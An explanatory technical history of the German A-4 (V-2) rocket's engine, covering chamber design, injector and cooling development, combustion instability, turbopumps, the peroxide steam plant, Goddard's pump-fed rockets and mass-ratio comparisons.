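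### Thiel's short, round chamber

Walter Thiel designed the A-4's combustion system. According to the biographical article *Walter Thiel*, he was a chemist who earned his doctorate in 1934, at 24, and Dornberger persuaded him to leave university research and take charge of propulsion at Kummersdorf. Thiel died in the first large air raid on Peenemünde, in August 1943, before the A-4 went into service.

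Earlier designers had made their chambers long and narrow to give the propellants more time to mix. Thiel noticed that poor combustion was reducing the engines' performance and concentrated on the mixing itself. Finer sprays made the propellants burn sooner, so the chamber could be shorter. McCutcheon says Thiel made it nearly spherical because a sphere has the most volume for its surface area. A sphere has about a fifth less wall to cool than a cylinder of equal volume that is three times as long as it is wide.

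Thiel also raised the pressure, but sources disagree about how far. Perring calculated about twenty atmospheres from the nozzle's proportions. McCutcheon's engine table gives 218 to 239 lb per square inch, or 15 to 16 atmospheres, which fits the thrust better. At twenty atmospheres, an engine with a throat 0.40 m wide would have produced about 35 tonnes of thrust, but the A-4's produced 25.

The fuel was another compromise between performance and temperature. The army had mixed water into its alcohol since the A-1. The water made the flame cooler and the burning smoother, and it made the fuel a better coolant. But a quarter of the fuel was then water, which does not burn. In the A-4, 15 kg of water went through the engine each second, 11% of the total flow.

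The group also tried petrol, about six or seven years before the interrogations. It burned less well than alcohol and covered the people on the test stand in soot. Von Braun objected mainly that petrol cooled the wall unevenly and formed pockets of gas in the jacket. Gas carries away far less heat than liquid, so the metal next to a pocket can quickly overheat.

### Eighteen small burners in one engine

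Better sprays took four years of testing, from September 1937 to the final choice in September 1941, according to V2 Rocket History's *A close-up look at the V2 rocket engine's fuel injector inserts*. Thiel's team worked with Gustav Schlick, a Dresden company that made spray nozzles but had no experience with rockets. Some of their nozzles made the fuel swirl as it left the hole, which broke it into smaller droplets.

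A 1938 German patent in the names of Thiel and Dornberger claimed that these swirl nozzles improved chamber performance by 30%. The test results do not seem to support that. Engineers later removed many of the swirl nozzles from A-4 engines with little or no measurable loss.

The early experiments used chambers of about one tonne of thrust, each with a single burner cup. Liquid oxygen sprayed into the cup from a perforated brass head in the middle, and alcohol sprayed in from the wall around it. The next chamber had three cups and gave 4 tonnes. The group then went straight to 18 cups and 25 tonnes for the A-4, which avoided the need to design a large burner. Each of its cups accounted for about 1.4 tonnes of thrust, hardly more than the cups in the smaller engines.

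McCutcheon says the team used 18 cups to keep combustion stable in the large engine. The team also wanted a chamber with one large injector but could not perfect it before production had to start, so the engine had a complicated head. Each cup had 120 oxygen holes and 68 alcohol openings, for a total of 3,384 openings in the engine. McCutcheon says that all 68 alcohol openings were screwed-in nozzles. According to V2 Rocket History, that was true of a prototype cup from 1940–41, but the standard cup had 44 screwed-in nozzles and 24 plain drilled holes. Both counts total 68, so the two accounts probably describe different stages of one design.

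Because the nozzles screwed in, the team could test different sprays quickly without rebuilding the head, and they expected to learn from the results how to design a simpler one. But their measurements were too coarse for that. They judged a spray pattern by exhaust velocity and chamber pressure, which could reveal the difference between 40 and 45 jets but not between 70 and 75. They found a pattern that worked but had no general understanding of why, so they could not calculate a better one.

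The cups also had a cooling problem. The metal stayed cool near the oxygen spray, but the lower part of a cup could be well above 700 °C by the end of a burn. The copper-alloy nozzles there began to distort at around 600 °C and could fail completely above 800 °C. The engineers drilled four tiny holes in the face of each lower nozzle so that a little fuel would flow over the metal and cool it.

The engineers disagreed in 1945 about who deserved the credit. Von Braun told his interrogators that the burner cup was his own essential patent, while Lindenberg said that researchers at Dresden had settled the design of the fuel nozzles. Gollin suspected that professors at Dresden and similar institutes had done most of the fundamental research. Von Braun had a reason to emphasize his own part, because he was hoping for work in Britain or America. The 1938 patent and the other reports in Gollin suggest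 that Thiel was the main designer, with considerable help from Dresden.

### The jacket and the film together

In the finished engine, alcohol entered the double wall near the end of the nozzle, flowed up past the throat and around the chamber, and reached the burner cups at the top. Friction in the double wall lowered the alcohol's pressure by about 5 atmospheres, which the pumps had to supply in addition to the chamber pressure.

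Some of the alcohol left the jacket early through small pipes, which carried it to rings of holes in the inner wall. There it spread over the metal and evaporated. This method, called film cooling, deliberately leaves the propellants poorly mixed beside the wall to protect it, while the rest burn properly.

Before firing, a metal with a low melting point filled the 144 holes just upstream of the throat, four in each of 36 screw plugs. When the wall grew hot, the metal melted and the film began to flow, giving the most vulnerable part of the engine extra cooling without a valve or sensor. Because the metal melted away, it can't be seen in a used engine.

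McCutcheon puts the film's share at about 3% of the fuel. The engineers in Gollin's report described the holes but did not say how much flowed through them, so the figure lacks independent support, but it is plausible. Three per cent of a fuel flow of 60 kg a second is 1.8 kg a second, and evaporating that much diluted alcohol absorbs a little over 2 megawatts. That is a fifth to two-fifths of the heat the whole jacket carried away, and the film used just over 1% of the propellants. A larger share would have protected the wall better but wasted more fuel.

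The jacket and the film together kept the chamber cool enough to be made of mild steel, and Perring found no damage from overheating in the captured examples he studied. The only trouble he noticed was that hot parts of the engine grew longer while the pipes attached to them stayed cold, so the builders put loops in the pipes of later rockets to let them flex.

### Unstable combustion after the A-4

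Later engineers kept both cooling methods. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 Rocket* notes that the engines of the Apollo Moon rocket and the space shuttle used them. Designers became able to calculate cooling with reasonable confidence, but not how to keep a large flame steady.

When a flame flickers, the gas around it expands unevenly and sends out a sound wave. The wave bounces off the chamber wall and disturbs the flame again. If each disturbance arrives at the right moment, the next wave is stronger, and the pressure swings grow until something limits them or the chamber breaks. The swings in a rocket engine can reach 40% of the normal chamber pressure, according to Laurent's *Low-Order Modeling and High-Fidelity Simulations for the Prediction of Combustion Instabilities* (2020).

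A small test engine may not reveal the problem, because the frequency of these waves depends on the size of the chamber. The most damaging waves run across the chamber. They oscillate hundreds of times a second in full-size rocket engines and several thousand times a second in small test chambers, so a flame that burns steadily in a small chamber may still become unstable in a large one. The A-4's 18 burner cups were one way to limit this risk, though their flames still shared a single chamber.

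The best-known case is the F-1, which powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket in the 1960s and 1970s. Early in its development, unstable combustion was violent enough to destroy the chamber. Engineers at NASA and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, solved the problem by trial and error, mainly by rearranging the injectors and testing again. Two decades after the A-4, their method still resembled Thiel's. Laurent says they destroyed many prototypes and went a billion dollars over budget.

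It is still hard to predict which chambers will be unstable. Quinlan (2026), in *Ensemble Floquet Decomposition of a Transverse Combustion Instability in a Swirl-Stabilized Flame*, studied a laboratory burner that fires across a duct with movable ends. Combustion was steady at hundreds of duct settings, but only one setting produced a strong, pure tone, at 170 oscillations a second, and a standard method of analysis failed to pick it out. The burner runs on hydrogen, methane and air and is far smaller than a rocket engine, but it allows detailed measurements that would be very difficult in an engine.

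Computer simulation cannot yet replace the tests. Gatza and Huang (2026), in *Component-Based Reduced-Order Modeling Framework for Rocket Combustion Dynamics in Multi-Injector Configurations*, estimate that a detailed simulation of a full-size engine with hundreds of injectors would take more than ten billion processor-hours, which is over a year on a million processors. They instead build simplified models of the individual parts and join them, a method they have demonstrated on a model combustor with seven injectors.

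The cooling calculation, by contrast, is now routine enough for an AI agent to carry out. In *RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026), an agent designed a chamber for liquid oxygen and kerosene with 500 newtons of thrust, slightly less than Wyld's motor gave in 1941. Performance still conflicted with cooling. At the mixture that gave the highest performance, none of the 74 cooling designs the agent tried met all the limits. The engineers had authorized it to use more fuel in the mixture if that happened, and 8 of the 70 designs it then tried passed. The chosen mixture has a design exhaust velocity of about 1,770 m/s, less than the A-4's. The work was done entirely in simulation, and the checks of temperature, flow and strength assumed steady burning, so they could not show whether the flame would stay steady.

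## Pumping the propellants

The A-4's engineers had to force the propellants into the chamber against the pressure of the burning gas. Weebau's *A4/V2 Design & Tech Data*, a reference page on the rocket, puts the chamber pressure at 15 bar (one bar is about one atmosphere). The pumps delivered the oxygen at 17.5 bar and the alcohol at 23 bar. The alcohol needed more pressure because it went through the cooling jacket first. McCutcheon's *German V-2* gives the same delivery pressures in pounds per square inch.

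The simplest way to supply this pressure is pressure feed, in which compressed gas pushes the liquids out of the tanks. The alternative is to keep the tanks at low pressure and pump the liquids into the chamber.

Pressure feed has almost no moving parts, and some experts preferred it. In *Report on Rocket Power Plants Based on T-Substance*, Hellmuth Walter called compressed gas "particularly suitable" for short-running, single-use rockets, although his own firm designed the steam drive for the A-4's pumps. A committee of the British Interplanetary Society chose solid fuel for the main thrust of its proposed Moon ship. It had decided that pumps and cooling systems would be too complex and expensive to develop, according to *Exploring the Unknown*, a collection of documents on spaceflight.

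### What pressure feed would have cost the A-4

As Tsiolkovskiy had argued in 1926, tanks that hold the full pressure are heavy. Take a cylindrical tank of radius r and length L, with a wall of thickness t. For each metre of length, gas at pressure p pushes the two halves of the cylinder apart with a force of 2rp. The wall on the two sides holds them together with a force of up to 2tσ, where σ is the stress the metal can safely carry. So the wall must have a thickness of at least pr/σ. Multiplying that by the wall's area, 2πrL, and by the density of the metal, ρ, gives its mass:

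wall mass = 2πrL × (pr/σ) × ρ = 2pVρ/σ

Here V is the tank's volume, πr²L, and the formula leaves out the ends. For a given metal, the wall's mass depends only on pressure times volume, so at the same pressure a larger rocket needs the same mass of tank wall for each kilogram of propellant.

The A-4 carried about 8.7 cubic metres of propellants, in nearly equal volumes, so the average pressure needed was about 20 bar, or 2 million pascals. A good alloy steel might safely carry 400 million pascals and has a density of 7,850 kg per cubic metre. The tank walls would then weigh

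2 × 2,000,000 × 8.7 × 7,850 / 400,000,000 ≈ 680 kg

and would be about 4 mm thick. The A-4's outer skin, by comparison, was about 0.6 mm thick.

The gas and its bottle add weight too. By the end of the burn, nitrogen at 20 bar has to fill all 8.7 cubic metres, which takes about 200 kg at room temperature. If the nitrogen is stored at 200 bar, some of it stays in the bottle, so the rocket has to carry about 225 kg. A spherical bottle made of the same steel would weigh another 570 kg. Storing the gas at a higher pressure would hardly help, because the smaller bottle would need a thicker wall.

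The added weight comes to nearly 1.5 tonnes. In return, the rocket would no longer carry its pumps, their steam plant or the light tanks that pumps allow. McCutcheon lists the whole engine at 2,484 lb (1,127 kg), so 700 kg is a reasonable guess for the total saving. The rocket would still be nearly 0.8 tonnes heavier, both full and empty, and its ideal speed would fall from 2,380 to about 2,130 m/s.

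The result depends heavily on the steel's strength, so the table also gives results for a weaker and a stronger steel. The ranges are based on the assumptions that gravity and air resistance reduce the rocket's speed by the same amount as in the real A-4, and that range grows with the square of the speed.

| Feed system | Safe stress in the steel | Tank walls, bottle and gas | Ideal speed | Approximate range |
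|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 200 million pascals | 2,730 kg | 1,830 m/s | 145 km |
| Pressure | 400 million pascals | 1,480 kg | 2,130 m/s | 240 km |
| Pressure | 800 million pascals | 850 kg | 2,330 m/s | 315 km |
| Pumps (A-4 as built) | – | – | 2,380 m/s | 335 km |

Dornberger wanted a range of 250 km. A pressure-fed rocket would have fallen far short of that with mild steel (near the top row of the table), come close with good alloy steel, and reached it with very strong steel.

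The A-4 is also a borderline case for pumps by a modern rule of thumb, since its ideal speed was below 3 km/s. *Multistage Rocket Optimization, Geophysics, and the Spacefaring Envelope of Habitable Super-Earths* (Som, 2026) cites a textbook rule that pumps become worthwhile above about that speed.

Goddard avoided the heavy bottle by carrying his nitrogen as a liquid and evaporating it in flight, first on 19 April 1932, as he described in *Liquid-propellant Rocket Development* (1936). But the table also makes pressure feed look better than it was. At 20 bar, nitrogen turns liquid at about −157 °C, so some of it would have condensed on the liquid oxygen at −183 °C, and the rocket would have needed more gas. Strong steel is also hard to weld without weakening it.

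Pumps let the designers reach 250 km with thin tanks and ordinary metals, though other ways of reaching that range were conceivable.

### Power for the pumps

For a mass flow ṁ, a pressure rise Δp, a liquid of density ρ and a pump of efficiency η, the power needed to drive it is

P = ṁΔp/(ρη)

The A-4 burned 58 kg of alcohol and 72 kg of oxygen a second, or about 130 litres of liquid in all. Leaving out the efficiency for the moment, the useful power is

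alcohol: 58 × 2,300,000 / 860 ≈ 155,000 watts

oxygen: 72 × 1,750,000 / 1,140 ≈ 111,000 watts

The total is about 270 kW, or slightly less after allowing for the low pressure already in the tanks. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force gives the turbine's output as 580 horsepower, or 430 kW, so the pumps turned a little over 60% of it into useful work. That is respectable compared with the 70% Som assumes for modern pumps. Som also cites about 45 megawatts for the pumps of one F-1 engine, roughly a hundred times the output of the A-4's turbine.

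Perring estimated 500 to 600 horsepower at 5,000 revolutions per minute. His power estimate was right, but his speed was probably too high. McCutcheon gives a normal range of 3,800 to 4,900 and describes a sensor on the fuel pump that shut the engine down above 5,000.

### From a fire pump to a turbopump

Von Braun began looking for a pump maker in mid-1935 and found Klein, Schanzlin & Becker (KSB), a firm in Frankenthal that made centrifugal pumps for fighting fires. In a centrifugal pump, a spinning wheel called an impeller flings liquid outward into a spiral casing, where the liquid slows and its speed turns into pressure. Such a pump can move a lot of liquid without being very large.

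The finished turbopump had a steam turbine in the middle, with the alcohol pump on one side and the oxygen pump on the other. All three turned at the same speed. The pressure from an impeller is proportional to the density of the liquid and the square of the speed at the rim. Alcohol is lighter than liquid oxygen and needed more pressure, so its impeller had to be about a third wider. Perring noticed that the two impellers differed but attributed this only to density, which would account for a difference of about 15%. He believed both liquids left the pumps at about 24 bar.

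Running both pumps from one turbine kept the two flows roughly in proportion, but no two castings were exactly alike. The builders corrected for this by fitting rings of different sizes in the pump outlets. If the proportion was wrong by 1%, one tank would run dry with about 40 or 50 kg left in the other. On a shot at full range, this would reduce the rocket's speed by 20 to 25 m/s.

V2 Rocket History's *A4 / V2 Rocket in detail* puts the design's total development time at seven years from 1935. KSB and Walter supplied the initial equipment, and the Peenemünde group had to make it work together. Drawings reproduced by V2 Rocket History show that in October 1940 a KSB subsidiary was still proposing a variant of one of its high-pressure fire pumps, with a turbine from another supplier. A KSB drawing from 1941 has many features of the final version. The design changed faster between August 1943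 and late 1944, as the rocket went into production.

### Steam from hydrogen peroxide

Gas from the main chamber, at 2,500 °C or more, would have destroyed the turbine. Walter had a cooler source of gas in concentrated hydrogen peroxide, which breaks down into water and oxygen when it touches a catalyst such as permanganate. The reaction releases enough heat to boil the water.

The temperature of the steam depends on the strength of the peroxide. According to Walter, at atmospheric pressure a 64.5% solution gives off just enough heat to turn all its water to steam. An 80% solution produces steam and oxygen at 465 °C, and pure peroxide reaches about 950 °C. The engineers could therefore set the turbine's temperature by choosing the strength of the peroxide, without having to light a flame or regulate a fuel mixture.

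The A-4 used 80% peroxide according to Weebau and 85% according to McCutcheon. Both give a steam temperature of about 385 °C, while Perring gives 420 °C. These temperatures are lower than Walter's figure for 80% peroxide, probably because the permanganate was dissolved in water, which absorbed some of the heat.

The A-4 carried 175 kg of peroxide and 22 kg of permanganate solution. Compressed gas at 32 bar pushed them into a small mixing chamber. The rocket therefore used pressure feed, but for about 130 litres of peroxide instead of 8,700 litres of propellants. Pressure times volume, which determines a tank's weight, was about one-fortieth of what it would have been if the propellants had been pressure-fed.

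The mixing chamber could be very small. The turbine used about 2.7 kg of peroxide a second, and Walter reported that finely sprayed permanganate could break down 1 kg of peroxide a second in one litre of space. He had also developed solid catalyst stones, which would have removed the need for a second liquid. By his figures, the A-4 would have needed 13 to 18 kg of them. But the flow wore the stones down, and acid left in ordinary peroxide fouled them.

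The steam plant was an inefficient heat engine. The peroxide released about 400 megajoules during a flight, and the turbine delivered about 28 megajoules, or 7%, to the pumps. One reason is that turbines and pumps work best at different speeds. The steam left its nozzles at roughly 1,000 m/s, and a simple turbine works best when its blades move at about half the speed of the steam. At 3,800 revolutions per minute, the rim of a wheel half a metre across moves at only 100 m/s. Turning the shaft faster would have made the turbine more efficient, but the pumps would have had more difficulty drawing in liquid smoothly.

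The designers recovered some of the lost energy by putting two rows of blades on the wheel. After the steam passed through the first row, fixed blades redirected it through the second. The turbine was still wasteful, but the designers accepted this because it ran for only about a minute. The peroxide made up 1.4% of the launch weight, so halving it would have saved less than 90 kg.

Producing strong peroxide was a separate problem. Textile manufacturers used peroxide widely, but it was usually sold at a strength of 30%, and stronger solutions had a reputation for exploding. Walter wanted to power submarines without air, and persuaded the German navy to support experiments in 1934. His suppliers could deliver only 60% peroxide at first, and later 85%. The army's tests showed that peroxide on its own could be made to detonate only above 87%, so the A-4's peroxide was just within the safe range.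 But peroxide mixed with alcohol in the worst proportion could detonate at a strength of only 45%, and the A-4 carried almost four tonnes of alcohol.

Peroxide turbines had already produced much more power than the A-4 needed. According to an account of the German work in the CIA's files, engineers measured 4,000 horsepower from a converted gas-turbine plant shortly after the end of 1936, about seven times the output of the A-4's turbine. Unlike the A-4's turbine, that plant did not have to fly or share a shaft with a liquid-oxygen pump.

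### Liquid oxygen beside hot steam

Liquid oxygen could boil inside the pump, a problem called cavitation. A liquid boils wherever its pressure falls low enough, and the pressure in a pump is lowest at the inlet, where the liquid speeds up. The bubbles interrupt the flow and make the engine run unevenly.

Liquid oxygen is especially prone to cavitation because it is close to boiling in its tank. If it speeds up to 10 m/s at the pump inlet, its pressure drops by almost 0.6 bar, but before launch each metre of oxygen above the pump adds only about 0.1 bar. Alcohol at room temperature, by contrast, can lose nearly an atmosphere of pressure before it boils.

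The Peenemünde group solved the problem by changing the width of the passages in the pumps and keeping some pressure in the tanks, which also stopped the tanks from collapsing as they emptied. Perring explained how the tanks were pressurized. A pipe near the nose let the oncoming air press on the alcohol. When the air became too thin, a valve closed the pipe and nitrogen from three bottles took over. Because any foreign substance in the oxygen tank risked an explosion, the designers passed a little of the liquid oxygen through a heat exchanger in the turbine's exhaust and returned it to the tank as gas.

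The large temperature differences inside the turbopump tended to warp it. Steam at 385 °C flowed a short distance from oxygen at −183 °C. A steel part 30 cm long changes length by about 2 mm between those temperatures, which is more than enough to make a spinning impeller rub against its casing. A flexible coupling between the turbine and the oxygen pump let their shafts shift slightly. The alcohol pump, which stayed near room temperature, was connected by grooves cut along the shaft.

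Leaks were dangerous on both sides of the turbine. Steam that reached the oxygen would freeze, and alcohol that reached the turbine would mix with hot gas that was more than a third oxygen by weight. Placing the turbine between the pumps at least kept the alcohol and the liquid oxygen apart. The engineers developed special seals and gaskets for the oxygen side but did not rely on them completely, so each pump also had a drain that carried leaking liquid out of the rocket.

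Bearings normally need oil or grease, which can explode in contact with liquid oxygen. The group gradually developed bearings lubricated by the pumped liquids themselves. The alcohol pump had ball bearings, while the oxygen pump had plain bearings, in which the shaft turns inside a smooth sleeve. Liquid oxygen is a poor lubricant, but the bearings had to last only for some tests and one flight.

McCutcheon says that a single fingerprint on a surface exposed to oxygen under pressure could cause an explosion, so the group had to work out special cleaning procedures for every part the oxygen touched.

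Valves caused so much trouble that Peenemünde set up a laboratory for them. Commercial valves were too heavy or could not withstand the liquids or the pressures. The steam plant needed several special types, including two that controlled the thrust. With only one open, the turbine ran slowly and the engine produced 8 tonnes of thrust. Opening the other as well raised the thrust to 25 tonnes. It dropped back to 8 tonnes near the end of the burn.

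A turbopump can also destroy itself if it runs out of liquid. The pumps then offer little resistance while the steam keeps driving the turbine, so the turbine speeds up until something breaks. The overspeed sensor was meant to stop the engine before that happened.

### Goddard's pumps

Goddard had tried pumps long before von Braun sought one. On 1 November 1923 he ran a motor on a test frame, with pumps on the rocket supplying petrol and liquid oxygen. In December 1925 he went back to gas pressure because it was simpler, and he used it for his first rocket flight three months later. One of his pressure-fed rockets reached 7,500 feet (about 2,300 m) on 31 May 1935.

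By 1938 Goddard thought a turbine-driven pump was the only major part he still lacked for high flights. That autumn he ran twenty stand tests of five small centrifugal pumps in Roswell, New Mexico. He chose two of them for four engine tests in January and February 1939. According to the February entry in Encyclopedia Astronautica's *Chronology*, the engine lifted 671 lb for 12 seconds.

Those tests convinced Goddard that he needed a better source of gas for the turbines. In the spring of 1939 he developed a small chamber that burned a little petrol in liquid oxygen to produce warm oxygen gas. The rocket already carried both liquids, so this avoided the extra ones that Walter's system required. But Goddard had to keep a flame burning steadily in a stream that was mostly cold oxygen, and too much petrol would have overheated the turbine. The best version ran steadily for 10 seconds.

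He then built complete rockets about 22 feet long. They weighed 190 to 240 lb empty and carried about 252 lb of propellants, which gives a mass ratio of 2.1 to 2.3, compared with 3.3 for the A-4. According to Encyclopedia Astronautica's *Goddard P-C*, he tried to fly them nine times and succeeded twice.

On 9 August 1940 a rocket rose 300 feet (about 90 m) at only 10 to 15 miles per hour. On 8 May 1941 another reached 200 or 250 feet, depending on the source, and tipped over. Both flights fell far short of what Goddard's pressure-fed rockets had done. The dates come from the captions in Goddard and Goddard (1941), *The Goddard Rocket Film Reels*.

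In one ground test, the engine averaged over 825 lb of thrust for 34 seconds, about 1.7 times the weight of a fully loaded rocket. With that thrust, the rocket of August 1940 would have passed 15 miles per hour in about a second, so it must have left the tower with barely enough thrust to lift itself.

Goddard's pumps were also much smaller than the A-4's. In the 34-second test they moved about 3 kg of propellants a second, compared with 130 kg for the A-4's. Pumping 3 kg a second at the A-4's pressures would take only about 6 kW of useful power, or 8 horsepower.

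The Smithsonian Institution's *Rockets, Missiles, and Spacecraft of the National Air and Space Museum* credits Goddard's rockets of 1939–41 with most of the basic principles and elements of later long-range rockets. The archivists who describe the photographs in Clark University's *The Goddard Rocket Researches* are harsher. They say that the rockets were too complex for Goddard and his small team to develop alone, that he disliked collaborating, and that he often changed several things at once between tests. If a test then failed, he might not know which change was to blame, and finding out could take months because he averaged only one test every 28 days.

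The two verdicts are compatible, because Goddard had the right parts and got them to work together on the ground but could not make them work reliably in flight. He stopped this work in October 1941, as his group moved to military contracts.

### How much came from existing industry

The pumps owed a great deal to KSB. V2 Rocket History points out that their spiral casing and flexible coupling closely resemble those on the firm's industrial pumps. An early twentieth-century KSB pump also appears to have had passages for lubricating the bearings and clearing trapped gas, as the A-4's pumps did. The two-row turbine was a Curtis type, which power stations had used since the early 1900s.

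A large German fire engine of the period pumped about 2,500 litres of water a minute at 8 bar. The A-4's alcohol pump moved about 4,000 litres a minute at 23 bar, which takes between four and five times the power. This was a large increase, but KSB could achieve it by building a larger or faster version of a machine it already understood.

The designers had much less experience to draw on with liquid oxygen. A fire pump handles water at ordinary temperatures, can use greased bearings and may leak a little without harm. The A-4's oxygen pump needed different seals, bearings and cleaning procedures, and inspectors X-rayed its casing at the points of highest stress. The pump also had to be light and run beside a steam turbine. Most of the new work therefore went into adapting known machines to liquid oxygen and to each other.

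The strong peroxide came from a navy programme originally meant for submarines. The A-4's builders could draw on that programme, KSB's experience and a turbine design several decades old, while Goddard developed his pumps, turbines and gas generator with a small team in his own workshop.

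## Making the empty rocket light enough

Dornberger recalled that the German ordnance report of 1931 almost ended the army's work on liquid propellants by concluding that a liquid-fuel rocket could never lift itself. That conclusion was based on a chamber that produced 60 lb of thrust, while its equipment weighed 400 lb.

The figures may well have been right, but they were for a test rig, which had little need to be light. At the exhaust velocity of the army's first rockets, about 1,400 m/s, a motor with 60 lb (27 kg) of thrust burns 0.2 kg of propellant a second, or less than 9 kg in a 45-second run. Mild-steel tank walls to hold this much at twenty atmospheres would weigh about 1.5 kg by the formula for pressure-fed tanks, and the motor need weigh only half a kilogram. That leaves about 16 kg for gas, valves, pipes and a casing before the rocket becomes too heavy to rise.

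Other people had already flown such rockets. Goddard's 1936 paper describes one weighing 33.5 lb that rose 2,000 feet on 30 December 1930. The chamber he chose for his flights in this period weighed 5 lb and produced up to 289 lb of thrust. The branch chief could not have read about this flight in 1931, but the Society for Space Travel made dozens of launches in Berlin that year. The army soon refuted the report with its own rockets. The A-1, built in 1932–33, had 660 lb of thrust and weighed 330 lb complete, less than the equipment of 1931. The A-2, with the same weight and thrust, flew in December 1934.

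### How weight grows with size

A rocket motor's weight grows roughly in proportion to its thrust. If the pressure stays the same, the thrust, the chamber volume and the weight of the chamber wall all grow with the flow of propellant. Goddard's 5 lb chamber produced 58 times its own weight in thrust, and Wyld's 2 lb motor produced about 67 times. The A-4's 422 kg motor produced 59 times its weight, although its thrust was 190 times that of Goddard's. The three motors differed in metal and pressure, so the close agreement is partly luck.

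The weight of tank walls, too, grows only in proportion to the propellant they hold. Small rockets are still at a disadvantage, because the thinnest walls a small tank could use are too thin to weld, and because some parts weigh much the same in any rocket. The A-1, an extreme case, weighed 150 kg and carried 40 kg of propellants. Its gyroscope, a heavy spinning wheel meant to hold the rocket upright by force, weighed another 40 kg. The A-4's two gyroscopes together weighed less than 10 kg, because they only sensed direction while rudders did the steering.

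These savings eventually run out. Doubling every dimension of a rocket multiplies its weight by eight but the cross-section of its walls by only four, so the stress in the walls doubles. A taller column of liquid also presses harder on the bottom of its tank, especially under acceleration.

RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946), a satellite study for the US Army Air Forces, found that tanks and similar parts became relatively heavier in very large rockets, so it favoured a middle range of sizes. In its four-stage alcohol rocket, structure, engine and controls make up 23% of the loaded weight in the smallest stage, which starts with a mass of 1.3 tonnes. The share is 16% at 5.4 tonnes, 18% at 24 tonnes and 17% at 106 tonnes. These are paper designs, but they suggest that rocket stages gain most of the benefit of size by about 5 tonnes.

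Peenemünde's designers did not expect a larger rocket to have a much smaller share of its weight in structure either. Their proposed A-10 booster would have weighed 87 tonnes fuelled and 25 tonnes empty, and carried a 13-tonne winged missile. The booster's structure would have been a quarter of the combined weight, slightly more than the A-4's share without its warhead. Some of the structural weight was for air brakes and a parachute, because the designers wanted to reuse the booster.

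### What 100 kg costs

Lifting off takes only enough thrust. Range is harder, because the rocket has to accelerate all its empty weight to the final speed. If a designer adds a small mass δ to the empty rocket and leaves the propellant unchanged, both masses in the rocket equation grow by δ, and the ideal speed falls by about

Δv = c δ (1/m₁ − 1/m₀)

For 100 kg on the A-4:

2,000 × 100 × (1/3,800 − 1/12,500) ≈ 37 m/s

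The speed lost by adding 100 kg to the empty rocket is 2.3% of the real rocket's final speed, and it shortens the range by nearly 5%, or about 15 km on the longest shots. The designer would have to add 230 kg of propellant to recover that speed. If the 100 kg replaced propellant instead, so that the launch weight stayed the same, the loss would be 53 m/s.

The army's range tables of August 1944 seem to contradict this. According to the extract in Gollin, 100 kg of extra launch weight shortened a 225 km shot by only 0.9 km. The tables were probably calculated for an engine that cut off at a set speed. A slightly heavier rocket then burns a little longer to reach that speed, using propellant that would otherwise have stayed in the tanks. The extra weight shortens the shot by the full amount only at maximum range, when there is no propellant to spare.

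### Seven rockets compared

The table includes the Wasserfall, an anti-aircraft missile that Peenemünde developed during the war but never used in combat, and the Viking, an American research rocket of the 1950s. The empty mass includes any payload. The ideal speeds are calculated from each engine's exhaust velocity near the ground.

| Rocket | Feed | Loaded mass | Empty mass | Mass ratio | Ideal speed |
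|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard, December 1930 | Pressure | 32 kg (estimate) | 15 kg | 2.1 at most (estimate) | 1,140 m/s at most (estimate) |
| A-2, 1934 | Pressure | 150 kg | 110 kg | 1.4 | 435 m/s |
| A-3, 1937 | Pressure | 750 kg | 300 kg (doubtful) | 2.5 (doubtful) | 1,500 m/s (doubtful) |
| Goddard, 1939–41 | Pumps | 200–223 kg | 86–109 kg | 2.1–2.3 | 800–1,300 m/s (estimate) |
| A-4, 1942 | Pumps | 12,500 kg | 3,800 kg | 3.3 | 2,380 m/s |
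| Wasserfall, 1945 | Pressure | 3,815 kg | 1,830 kg | 2.1 | 1,280 m/s |
| Viking, later model, 1952–55 | Pumps | 6,800 kg (estimate) | 1,350 kg (estimate) | 5 | 2,830 m/s |

The estimate for Goddard's 1930 rocket assumes that 33.5 lb was its empty weight and that it carried enough propellant for 20 seconds at full thrust, a typical run on his test stand. The rocket reached only about 500 miles per hour (220 m/s), so it probably carried much less propellant. For his pump-fed rockets, the upper speed uses the exhaust velocity he estimated for his earlier chambers, just over 5,000 feet per second. The lower speed assumes that his 34-second ground test used a full load of propellant. The Viking's masses follow from its thrust, burning time and mass ratio.

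The A-3's figures are the least reliable. The rocket was certainly an improvement on the A-2. Zak says in *A3* that its designers replaced the heavy nitrogen bottle with liquid nitrogen and made the tanks of light alloys, to hold 1,000 lb of propellants at twenty atmospheres. The table's ratio of 2.5 comes from Gollin's loaded and propellant weights. Gollin gives the same weights for the A-5, the test rocket that followed it and used the same basic engine, but Schulze lists the A-5 at 1,200 lb empty and 1,800 lb at launch, a ratio of only 1.5.

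Neither ratio fits the A-5's performance. With a ratio of 2.5, it should have flown faster than sound, but it never did. It would have carried too little propellant at 1.5 to produce its listed thrust for the listed 45 seconds, unless its exhaust was faster than the A-4's. The true ratio was probably in between, and the same may be true of the A-3. Zak adds that its growing payload put supersonic flight out of reach, which suggests the finished rocket was heavier than planned.

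### Where the A-4's empty weight lay

A translated German manual, reproduced in ww2data's *German Explosive Ordnance* (2019), lists the weight of the A-4 part by part.

| Section | Mass | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead | 1,000 kg | 750 kg of explosive, 250 kg of casing |
| Engine section | 931 kg | Motor 422 kg, turbopump 159 kg, gas bottles 76 kg, steam plant 73 kg |
| Tail and fins | 750 kg | Ribbed structure 475 kg, rudder motors 160 kg |
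| Middle section | 742 kg | Shell 418 kg, oxygen tank 121 kg, alcohol tank 76 kg |
| Control section | 450 kg | Batteries, electrical equipment, gyroscopes |
| Other parts | 105 kg | |

The total is about 4,000 kg, while the calculations here use 3,800 kg. *The A-4 Rocket* gives 3.9 tons. After the war, the US Army fired captured A-4s at White Sands in New Mexico. The launch and propellant weights in the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020) give an empty weight of 4,009 kg and a mass ratio of 3.2. The higher figure lowers the ideal speed by about 45 m/s.

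Together the tanks weighed only 197 kg and held about 8,700 kg of propellants, adding 2.3% to the weight of their contents. Because of the pumps, the tanks had to hold gas at only about 1.5 atmospheres above the outside air pressure. They were made of an aluminium-magnesium alloy, which also suits liquid oxygen because aluminium, unlike ordinary steel, does not turn brittle in extreme cold.

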